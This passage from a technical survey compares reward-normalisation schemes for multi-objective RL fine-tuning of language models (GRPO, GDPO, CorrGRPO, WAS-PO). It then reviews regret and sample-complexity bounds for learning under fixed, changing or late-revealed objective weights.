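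Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that passing two checks should produce a stronger signal than passing one. Their method, published in January 2026, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ ( rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ) ) / std(rₖ)

The last step subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. Some runs failed to converge without this step. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already used GDPO's main idea, normalising each reward separately, in September 2025, and *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposed it in the same month as GDPO.

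The next table leaves out GDPO's batch step.

| Rewards of the two completions | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO separates the first two rows, but its column is the middle column multiplied by √2, so in this example removing the division works just as well.

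Liu and colleagues also describe three completions with first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1). Each completion's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO's advantages are nonzero, which is true for each reward separately. With equal weights, however, the two sets of advantages, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), add up to zero for each completion.

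### The effective weights

The two methods differ once the rewards have different spreads. For a prompt x, we can rewrite GDPO's advantage as

Σₖ ( wₖ / σₖ(x) ) rₖ − constant

where σₖ(x) is the standard deviation of reward k within the group. The constant does not affect the expected gradient, so the update for this prompt follows

Σₖ ( wₖ / σₖ(x) ) ∇Jₖ(x)

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for updates that treat the spreads as constants. The effective weight of objective k is therefore wₖ/σₖ(x). It varies by prompt and changes as the policy learns, so no single weighted sum describes all of training.

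In the three-action problem with weights of (0.45, 0.55), the third action, (0.6, 0.6), is best. The table shows how GDPO behaves with these weights at two stages of training, calculated with exact averages over the policy.

| Policy | Spread of first reward | Spread of second reward | Effective weights, rescaled to sum to one | Action with the highest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action a third of the time | 0.41 | 0.41 | (0.45, 0.55) | third |
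| Second action 10%, third 90% | 0.18 | 0.12 | (0.35, 0.65) | second |

At first the effective weights equal the chosen ones. Once the first action has disappeared, the second reward varies less than the first, so its effective weight rises. GDPO then pushes the policy away from the best action, which it was already taking 90% of the time. GRPO favours the third action in both cases. GDPO can make the same error whenever a group contains only two kinds of completion, because normalising each reward separately then preserves which kind is better on each objective but not by how much.

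For pass-or-fail rewards, the distortion is limited in small groups but grows with group size. Olaleye and colleagues note that in groups of four, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the completions get the same reward. If 15 of 16 completions are short enough and 8 are correct, the standard deviations are 0.25 for length and 0.52 for correctness, so length has about twice its intended weight relative to correctness.

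Continuous rewards are riskier because their spread can be almost zero. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, the length reward of acceptable completions could range only from 0.61 to about 0.76. GDPO stretched these small differences to the same scale as any other reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread also amplifies the noise in a prompt's gradient. A reward that is exactly constant within a group contributes nothing.

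The batch step changes the size of the update but not the ratio between objectives. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, if only M of B groups have any spread, this step multiplies their advantages by √(B/M). Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have no spread on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems. The remaining groups would then have advantages 34% larger than under GRPO.

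### Is information really lost?

Liu and colleagues' main criticism of GRPO is the familiar one that different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that when the other completions are fixed, a completion's advantage depends only on the total of its rewards.

A fixed weighted sum with equal weights gives the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value, so it is correct to treat them the same. An update that preferred one would optimise a different objective. If the designer prefers one, the weights are wrong. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each method can produce and treat a higher count as a sign of greater precision, but adding random noise to the rewards would also raise the count.

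The division erases the size of reward differences, which is a real loss, but this happens even with one reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both have the same advantages after the division, although the quality gap is ten times larger in the first. *SAPD* (2026) shows more generally that, without ε, the Euclidean norm of a group's advantages is always √G, however small the raw differences are.

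Dividing by the standard deviation can measurably worsen results. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Under both rules, the division made the probabilities too extreme and worsened the scores, though the model's top choice was right about as often as without it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a run without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak than one with it.

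GDPO does not solve this problem, because it also divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group. If the two completions in a group have length rewards of 0.70 and 0.71, their normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1.

A better argument for separate normalisation is that it makes the units of the rewards irrelevant. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how their method ranks completions. In their main experiment, they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO concentrated on readability, whose scores varied more. In one example, the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

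With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO scored 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for readability, while MO-GRPO scored 0.66 and 0.69. In comparisons judged by an independent language model, GRPO's translations beat the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO's. But the objective was the equally weighted sum of the raw scores, and GRPO's sum was higher (1.50 against 1.35), so the fault was in the equal weights.

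*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relationship in units of standard deviations, where GRPO weights each reward by its spread. Neither method is neutral, so the designer has to decide whether a weight applies to one unit of the raw reward or to one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is the more natural unit, the designer can measure each reward's spread once, before training, and divide the reward by that constant. This puts the rewards on a common scale and keeps the weights fixed.

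### GDPO on tool calls and maths

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must write correct calls to outside programs in a required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with four completions per prompt and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
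|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3B model the gap was smaller, with an accuracy of 40.9% for GDPO and 39.2% for GRPO.

The 0% is surprising because, within a group, GRPO weights the two objectives in the same ratio whether or not it divides by the standard deviation. The division does change the balance between prompts, which may explain the result. If one completion in four has the right format and all are equally correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the differences in reward. In a group whose total rewards have a standard deviation of 2, dividing halves the differences. Removing the division therefore cuts the weight of groups like the first, where only format varies, to a quarter of what it was relative to groups like the second.

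Olaleye and colleagues later trained the same 1.5B model on tool calls with somewhat different rewards and did not reproduce GDPO's advantage. With two rewards, accuracy on new prompts was 0.479 for GRPO and 0.474 for GDPO over seven runs. With three, GDPO scored higher, at 0.446 to 0.397, but GRPO's results varied widely. With four, GRPO averaged 0.519 and GDPO 0.516 over two runs.

In Liu and colleagues' maths experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows the results on AIME, the hardest of the five tests.

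| Model | Accuracy: original | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO was better than GRPO on both objectives for all three models, although both methods lost some of the original accuracy. GRPO must have optimised less well, because a different trade-off cannot explain this result. If GRPO had reached its own optimum, its policy would be Pareto optimal, and GDPO could not have beaten it on both objectives (leaving aside differences between training and test problems). In the 1.5B run, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. On the other four tests, the accuracy gap was often small, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

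With three rewards for writing code, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers were too long. On CodeContests, for example, 2.5% of GDPO's programs had bugs, compared with 3.9% for the other method.

### Lowering the length weight

Liu and colleagues then tried to favour correctness by lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 while keeping the correctness weight at 1. They repeated the sweep with a conditioned reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if it is also correct. The next table gives DeepSeek-R1-7B's average accuracy on the five maths tests and the share of its answers over the length limit, both in per cent. The original model scored 68.0% and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of answers.

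| Length weight | GRPO, any short answer | GDPO, any short answer | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

With the ordinary length reward, moderate changes in the weight had little effect. Some results moved in the direction that would fail the monotonicity test, but by amounts small enough to be noise. On AIME, however, GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight fell.

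Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that the model optimises the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. A simpler explanation follows from the exchange rate between the two rewards. Shortening an answer enough to earn the length reward adds w, so it raises the expected total reward whenever it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than w. At a weight of 0.5, shortening is worthwhile for any accuracy loss below 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 for any loss below 25. For most problems, most of the weights in the sweep may therefore lie on one side of the breakpoints. GDPO makes this worse, because a length reward that nearly every answer earns has a small spread and so a larger effective weight.

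The conditioned reward changes this calculation. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p when it writes at length and p − d when it keeps the answer short. The long answer earns p on average and the short one earns (p − d)(1 + w), so shortening pays only if

d < pw / (1 + w)

For w = 0.25 and a problem the model solves 60% of the time, conditioning lowers the largest acceptable loss of accuracy from 25 points to 12. If the model solves the problem 10% of the time, the limit is 2 points, whereas under the ordinary length reward losing all 10 would be acceptable. This fits the table, where conditioning allowed more long answers and generally raised accuracy, and the length weight had a clearer effect.

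Conditioning is still compatible with a fixed weighted sum. It replaces the objective "short" with "short and correct", and the same results about weights and Pareto optimality apply to the new pair of objectives.

Other teams use similar rules. Bai and colleagues cap a completion's general quality score if the completion fails too many specific requirements. Ye and colleagues reward good style only if the caption's length is close enough to that of a reference caption. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, recommends conditioning secondary rewards on correctness after four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline that already did this. One of the four runs crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence against separate normalisation.

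### Methods that use correlations

Conditioned rewards rise and fall together, and several methods from 2026 adjust for such correlations. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's weighted total and change only the divisor:

Aⱼ = ( Rⱼ − mean(R) ) / ( √( Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ ) + ε )

where ρₖₗ is the correlation between rewards k and l within the group. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, which GRPO's divisor of 3.94 mostly reflects. The correlations give a divisor of 2.32, so this group's advantages are 1.7 times as large. As in GRPO, all the completions in a group share the divisor, which preserves the ratio between the objectives and changes only the importance of each prompt.

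CorrGRPO does not distinguish between the two cases that motivated GDPO. For totals of 0 and 1 with one reward constant, the divisor is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. For totals of 0 and 2, the rewards are perfectly correlated, so the divisor is 2 and the advantages are again −0.5 and 0.5. CorrGRPO nevertheless did better than GDPO in coding experiments with seven rewards. The table shows the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks.

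| Qwen2.5-Coder model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GRPO and GDPO performed almost equally except at 7B. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on average in tool calling and in most tests of whether an agent resists malicious instructions, but those experiments did not include GDPO.

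The formula has a weakness when objectives conflict. If a group from the three-action problem contains only the second and third actions, the two rewards have a correlation of −1. The correlations then sum to zero, leaving only ε in the divisor. With equal weights, the totals still differ by 0.1, so the advantages become very large. Implementations should set a minimum for the divisor.

Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, goes further and removes the correlations between rewards before applying the weights. This can make an effective weight negative. For two rewards with weights a > b, this happens when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). In a maths experiment with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, the threshold was 0.55 and the correlation began at about 0.98. Training then discouraged the right format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calls with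 three or four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO but was no more accurate on new prompts.

Bai and colleagues combine a similar step with a normalisation that limits the influence of outliers. On a small model, their method raised the instruction-following score to 83.6%, compared with 78.6% for GDPO and 76.5% for GRPO. However, the model's creative-writing score fell from 30.1% before training to 21.5%, the lowest of the three methods. On the much larger LongCat-Flash, their method scored higher than GRPO on both tasks.

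### Logging the effective weights

The next table summarises the weight that each method gives objective k on prompt x, before any rescaling of the whole batch.

| Method | Effective weight | Same ratio on every prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, centred only | wₖ | Yes |
| GRPO | wₖ / spread of the total on x | Yes |
| CorrGRPO | wₖ / correlation divisor on x | Yes |
| GDPO and MO-GRPO | wₖ / spread of reward k on x | No |
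| WAS-PO | Decorrelated weight / spread of reward k in the batch | Yes, but it changes over training and can be negative |

A designer can check which weights a run really uses as follows.

1. Find out how the program combines rewards. In TRL, a common training library, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to `normalize_then_sum` turns on GDPO.
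2. Save every completion's separate rewards, both before and after any conditioning, along with its final advantage.
3. For each reward, log the typical spread within a group and the share of groups where the spread is zero.
4. Calculate the effective weights for each prompt from the table and rescale them so that their absolute values sum to one. Log the median and the range as well as the average, since a few prompts with tiny spreads can dominate.
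5. Check the result by regressing the final advantages on the rewards, after subtracting each group's means from both. Within one group, the coefficients are the effective weights, provided that there are more completions than rewards and no reward is a linear combination of the others. This also catches programming errors such as a reward that never reaches the update.
6. On a saved batch, multiply one reward by 10 and divide its weight by 10. If the advantages change, the program is not applying the weights to the raw rewards.
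7. Track each objective's average raw reward and their weighted sum on prompts kept out of training. The average of the normalised advantages is always about zero and shows no progress.

In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) log another quantity, the share of pairs within a group whose advantages are nearly equal. For a fixed weighted sum, nearly equal advantages signal a problem only if the two members of the pair have different weighted totals.

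If the effective weights drift and the designer wants a fixed weighted sum, the most direct remedy is to subtract each group's mean from the weighted totals and divide by one number for the whole batch. This keeps the ratio between objectives and the balance between prompts as intended. Except for step size, this method is the same as the variant that reached 0% correct format in Liu and colleagues' test, so the designer needs to log each raw reward from the start. If one does not move, the designer can raise its weight openly. Some methods deliberately change the weights as objectives saturate, and the log also shows whether they do so as planned.

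## Estimating how much data is needed: regret and sample bounds

Even with the intended weights, an agent can learn a poor policy if it has seen too little of its environment. For small problems, theorems bound how much data is enough. These bounds cover only the weighted return, so a designer also has to work out what they imply for each objective.

### Regret and sample complexity

Most of the theorems concern episodes of fixed length. Let H be the number of steps in an episode (H no longer stands for entropy), S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to one, so the weighted reward r_w also lies between 0 and 1, and its total over an episode is at most H. The agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

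Regret is the total weighted return that the agent loses while learning:

Regret(K) = Σₖ ( V(w) − w·J(πₖ) )

Here, as before, V(w) is the best possible weighted return, and πₖ is the policy in episode k. In the three-action problem with equal weights, an agent that always picks the first action loses 0.1 per episode, so its regret after 1,000 episodes is 100. An agent that learns has regret that grows more slowly than K.

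Sample complexity is the number of episodes an agent needs before it can return, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of V(w). A regret bound leads to a sample complexity bound. If the agent stops after K episodes and deploys one of its K policies at random, its expected shortfall is Regret(K)/K. When regret is at most C√K, the shortfall is at most C/√K. This is below ε after C²/ε² episodes, and halving ε quadruples that number.

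Other theorems assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. Sample complexity then counts calls to the simulator. An episode contains H transitions, but the agent can only collect data from states it reaches, so we cannot convert episodes into calls by multiplying by H.

### Optimism and shrinking bonuses

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard algorithm for the episodic case, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). Before each episode it does the following:

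1. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency, P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a), where N counts past visits.
2. Give each state and action a bonus, b(s, a), proportional to H/√N(s, a).
3. Work backwards from the last step to calculate optimistic values, capped at H: Q(s, a) = r_w(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + b(s, a), where V(s′) is the highest Q in the next state.
4. Take the action with the highest Q in every state.

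The bonus makes the agent try actions it knows little about. Suppose each trip of the delivery robot is a separate episode and the weights are (0.7, 0.3). The true weighted returns are 0.56 for the main road and 0.44 for the back road. For simplicity, let the bonus be 1/√N. If 80 of the robot's 100 trips by the main road were on time, it scores that road 0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66. If one of its five trips by the back road was on time, it scores that road 0.44 + 0.45 = 0.89 and takes it again. If a fifth of the back-road deliveries keep arriving on time, that road's bonus falls below 0.22 after the 21st trip, and the robot returns to the main road. The 16 extra trips add 16 × 0.12 = 1.92 to the regret.

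To bound the regret, Azar and colleagues first show that, with high probability, the optimistic values are never below the true optimal values. When this holds, the regret in one episode is at most the optimistic value of the chosen policy minus its true value. They then trace this difference through the episode and find that it comes mainly from the bonuses at the visited states and from estimation errors of the same order.

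It remains to add up the bonuses. Repeated visits to one state and action contribute

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N

There are SA pairs of a state and an action, and their visits add up to HK. The total is largest when the agent visits all the pairs equally often, which gives

SA × 2√( HK/(SA) ) = 2√(SAHK)

Multiplying by the factor H in the bonus gives regret of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithms.

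Replacing H in the bonus with the standard deviation of the next state's estimated value removes one factor of H inside the root. The variances along an episode add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most H², whereas the simple bonus allows for H² at every step and so H³ in total. The improved bound is of order √(H²SAK), and no algorithm can beat this rate on every problem by more than logarithmic factors.

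### Fixed weights

Since fixed weights reduce the problem to a single reward, the bound √(H²SAK) does not depend on the number of objectives. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) reaches the same conclusion. The agent has to learn the transitions, which all the objectives share. Azar and colleagues add that unknown, noisy rewards pose no real difficulty.

This rate applies only after a long initial period, called the burn-in, because the full bound also contains a term of order H²S²A that does not depend on K. This term becomes negligible only after about H³S³A steps. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) corrects the corresponding threshold for the simpler bonus to H times the published value and reduces the constants in both bounds.

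The MVP algorithm, from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has the best possible rate for every number of episodes, with no burn-in, but its constants are much larger. Drago and colleagues compared the algorithms on RiverSwim, where an agent must keep swimming against a current to reach the best reward. MVP's regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the test ended, while UCBVI's growth had slowed. Using the smaller bonus also cut UCBVI's regret by a factor of 1.87 without changing its rate. Constants that the theory usually ignores can therefore matter more in practice than the rate.

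### Weights that change every episode

Wu and colleagues study an agent that receives new weights at the start of each episode, possibly chosen by an adversary. They measure its regret against the best policy for each episode's weights, a demanding standard. If the weights in the three-action problem alternate between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the best policies earn 0.9 every time. No single policy averages more than 0.6, so a fixed policy's regret grows by at least 0.3 per episode on average.

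Their algorithm, MO-UCBVI, keeps one set of transition counts and recalculates the optimistic values whenever the weights change. It also needs a larger bonus. With fixed weights, the estimated transitions only have to predict the value of one best policy accurately. Now they have to do so for every weight vector that might arrive. Wu and colleagues cover the possible weights with a fine grid and require the estimates to be accurate at all its points together. For m objectives, the number of grid points grows exponentially with m. The proof pays only for the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to m. It can instead cover all possible value functions, each a list of S numbers, at a cost proportional to S. The resulting regret is of order

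√( min{m, S} H²SAK )

With ten objectives and at least ten states, the bound is about 3.2 times as high as with fixed weights, and reaching the same average regret takes ten times as many episodes.

### Weights revealed after data collection

Sometimes the agent must collect all its data before anyone chooses the weights, which Wu and colleagues call preference-free exploration. In their method, the agent sets every reward to zero while exploring and maximises only the bonuses, which lead it to rarely visited states and actions. Once it receives the weights, it plans with the stored counts. The exploration bonus is large enough that the planning error in each round is at most a constant multiple of the bonus total from exploration. The average bonus total falls as data accumulates, so the planning error also falls. The method needs about min{m, S} H³SA/ε² episodes.

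A designer who already knows which weights to try can need less data. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider M known rewards and require a good policy for each. Their method needs about H³SA log M/ε² episodes and has no burn-in. It makes an optimistic and a conservative estimate of how good its policies are for each reward, then collects data more often for the rewards where the two estimates are furthest apart. Data collected for one reward also improves the estimates for the others, because all the rewards share the same transitions.

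This result applies to a sweep over weights because each weight vector defines one known reward. For the earlier grid of 1,001 weight vectors, training separately on each multiplies the data by 1,001, while training on all of them together multiplies the bound by log 1,001, or about 7. The saving requires sharing transition data between runs, which an ordinary sweep does not do.

### The near-minimax bound for all weights

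In November 2026, Wang settled how the number of objectives affects the cost of serving all weights when a simulator is available. A bound is minimax if it gives the lowest cost that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem. Up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the minimax number of simulator calls is

(SAH³/ε²) × min{ S, log(em) }

where H now stands for 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of a discounted problem, and e is about 2.718. With one objective, log(em) is 1, and the formula gives the known cost for a single reward. The factor is 3.3 for ten objectives and 7.9 for a thousand, whereas earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to m.

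The theorem requires finitely many states (at least three) and actions (at least two), transitions that do not change over time, known rewards between 0 and 1, H ≥ 2 and ε ≤ H/4096. With probability at least 3/4, the policies must be within ε of the best for every weight vector and from every starting state. The algorithm samples every state and action equally often, estimates the transitions, and plans for a slightly rounded version of the requested reward.

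The logarithm comes from rounding the weights. We can treat the weights as probabilities, draw k objectives at random and average their rewards. If k is about log(4SA)/(2η²), some such average is within η of the weighted reward for every state and action. With 1,000 state-action pairs and η = 0.1, averages of 415 rewards are enough, even if there are a million objectives. With m objectives, there are at most mᵏ such averages, so the logarithm of their number is at most k log m.

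However, a final error of ε requires η to be about ε/H, which makes k proportional to H²/ε². Requiring accuracy for all these averages at once would multiply the number of calls by the same factor. Wang avoids this with chaining, which starts from a crude approximation of the reward and repeatedly halves η, bounding only the change in value at each stage. Finer stages involve more averages, but the changes in value are smaller and less variable, and the two effects cancel. Bounding this variability is the difficult step, because the best policy for the requested reward may not be the best for its approximations.

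The cap at S comes from a separate argument that covers all possible value functions, as in Wu and colleagues' proof. For the lower bound, Wang constructs problems in which an action can lead to any of d outcomes with unknown probabilities. Each subset of the outcomes has its own reward, which gives 2ᵈ rewards. An agent that can perform well on all of them must have learned all d probabilities, so the amount of data needed grows with d, the base-2 logarithm of the number of rewards.

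### A flawed lower-bound proof

Wu and colleagues also state that preference-free exploration needs at least about min{m, S} H²SA/ε² episodes, which would make the factor m unavoidable. Wang points out an error in the proof, which relies on a set of hard problems where a wrong action should lower the agent's return by more than ε. If the weights sum to one, the returns of all actions in these problems are within 2ε/m of each other. With two or more objectives, every action is then within ε of the best, so an agent could meet the requirement with no data.

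The error invalidates the proof but does not show that the statement is false. It also affects Wu and colleagues' lower bound on regret under changing weights, which they derive from the same theorem. Their algorithms and upper bounds do not depend on that theorem.

Chen and Zhang prove a lower bound with the factor min{S, log M} for M known rewards when transitions may differ from step to step. An agent that must handle all weights must also handle each reward alone, so it too needs a factor of about log m. The proved bounds on the number of episodes therefore leave a gap between log m and m. Wang's result closes this gap for simulator calls, which suggests that the factor m may be avoidable for episodes too. However, the problem is harder without a simulator because the agent has to reach each state by acting.

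### A numerical case

The table gives the leading term of each upper bound, without its constants and remaining logarithms. The example has 100 states, 10 actions, H = 20, ten objectives and an error of ε = 1, which is 5% of the highest possible return. For the simulator, H = 20 means a discount of 0.95.

| Task | Leading term | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | H²SA/ε² | 400,000 episodes |
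| New weights every episode, average regret of 1 | min{m, S} H²SA/ε² | 4 million episodes |
| Ten known weight vectors | H³SA log M/ε² | 18 million episodes |
| Any weights, revealed after data collection | min{m, S} H³SA/ε² | 80 million episodes |
| Fixed weights, with a simulator | H³SA/ε² | 8 million calls |
| Any weights, with a simulator | H³SA log(em)/ε² | 26 million calls |

The rows differ partly because Chen and Zhang allow the transitions to vary between steps of the episode, which adds a factor of H even when there is only one reward. Wang's matching lower bound requires an error below about 0.005 here, so at ε = 1 only the upper bound applies.

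None of these figures is a realistic estimate of how much data is needed. UCBVI's burn-in of H³S³A steps comes to 4 billion episodes. With all the constants from Drago and colleagues' analysis and 95% confidence, the regret bound stays above 20 per episode, the most any agent can lose, until nearly 8 trillion episodes have passed. The explicit sample size in Wang's proof is about 9 × 10¹⁶ calls, not 26 million. The bounds are useful for predicting how the amount of data needed changes, for example that doubling the number of states at least doubles it, or that fixing the weights in advance reduces it.

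### What the weighted error means for each objective

Suppose a policy π is within ε of the best weighted return. Could another policy improve objective i without making any other objective worse? Let π′ be such a policy, and let g be its gain on objective i. The other objectives contribute nothing negative to the difference in weighted return, so

wᵢ g ≤ w·J(π′) − w·J(π) ≤ V(w) − w·J(π) ≤ ε

and therefore g ≤ ε/wᵢ. An ε-optimal policy leaves at most ε/wᵢ of free improvement in objective i.

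For example, tossing a fair coin between the first two actions in the three-action problem earns (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, this is 0.1 below the best score, so the bound on free improvement is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The actual free improvement is 0.167, since a mix of the first and third actions earns (0.667, 0.5).

The bound is weak for objectives with small weights. If safety has a weight of 0.05 and ranges from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 in the weighted return allows a policy with no safety at all, even if full safety would not lower any other objective. To limit the free improvement in objective i to g, the designer needs ε = wᵢg, and the number of episodes grows as 1/(wᵢg)². In the numerical case, limiting it to 1 for an objective with a weight of 0.05 requires ε = 0.05 and 160 million episodes, 400 times the figure for fixed weights in the table.

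### Large errors near a breakpoint

Even a policy with no free improvement may be far from the intended trade-off. With weights (0.59, 0.41), the best policy in the three-action problem always takes the third action and earns (0.6, 0.6). A policy that takes the first and third actions equally often earns (0.8, 0.3), and its weighted return is

0.59 × 0.8 + 0.41 × 0.3 = 0.595

This score is only 0.005 below the best score of 0.6, yet safety has halved. The policy is Pareto optimal, so looking for ways to improve one objective without worsening another would not reveal the problem.

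We can bound this kind of error using the gap in weighted return between the best and next-best corners of the value set. Suppose the best corner is unique, and call this gap Δ. Every return vector is an average of corners. If the other corners have a total share q in a policy's average, the policy loses at least qΔ in weighted return. An ε-optimal policy therefore has q ≤ ε/Δ. If the corners differ by at most B on objective i, the policy's return on that objective is within Bε/Δ of the best corner's.

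The next table shows the lowest safety return that an error of 0.005 permits in the three-action problem.

| First weight | Gap to the next-best action | Intended safety return | Lowest safety return permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 0.6 | 0 |

Guaranteeing a safety return of 0.57 with weights (0.59, 0.41) requires an error ε of at most 0.0005, a tenth of what equal weights allow. The bound on the data needed grows as 1/ε², so it is 100 times larger for these weights, and at the breakpoint no amount of data is enough to guarantee that return.

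A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy limits how much a small error in the objective can change the individual returns. For one-step problems, we saw that the penalised objective of a policy π falls short of its maximum by exactly τ KL(π ‖ π*), where τ is the strength of the penalty and π* is the best policy. If the shortfall is at most ε, the divergence is therefore at most ε/τ. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two probability distributions by their divergence, every return with a range from 0 to 1 is then within √(ε/(2τ)) of its value under π*. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, this bound is 0.16, whatever the weights. It does not include the shift in π* that the penalty itself causes.

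### Linear models

Bounds that grow with S are uninformative when the number of states is very large. The best-studied solution is to assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. If each objective's reward is linear in these features, so is any weighted sum of the rewards, and the single-reward bounds again apply to any fixed weights.

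*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves a regret bound of order d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ for d features, H steps per episode and K episodes. The bound does not depend on the number of states, but its second term can be very large. With 10 features and 20 steps, the second term is 2.6 × 10¹⁷, so even ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative until after more than 10¹⁶ episodes.

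Linear models also change how much extra data is needed when the weights are unknown. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that about d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough for any reward revealed afterwards, and that even a single known reward can require d²H²/ε². Both bounds grow as d², whereas with a table of separate states, preparing for every possible reward requires an extra factor of S. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* (2026) handles weights that change or arrive late by keeping a separate estimate for each objective and combining them only on request. Combining past outcomes under weights chosen later can make learning statistically unreliable. For nonlinear scalarisation, Lin and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε² with linear models, up to an error that depends on the class of policies.

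All of this depends on the linear model being nearly correct. *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue et al., 2025) studies objectives in a strict order of priority and allows the model to be wrong by a small amount ζ. This error adds a term proportional to ζdH²K to the regret bound. Because the term grows linearly with K, more data does not reduce the average loss per episode that it allows. With 10 features and 20 steps, keeping that loss below 1 requires ζ below 0.00025, again ignoring constants.

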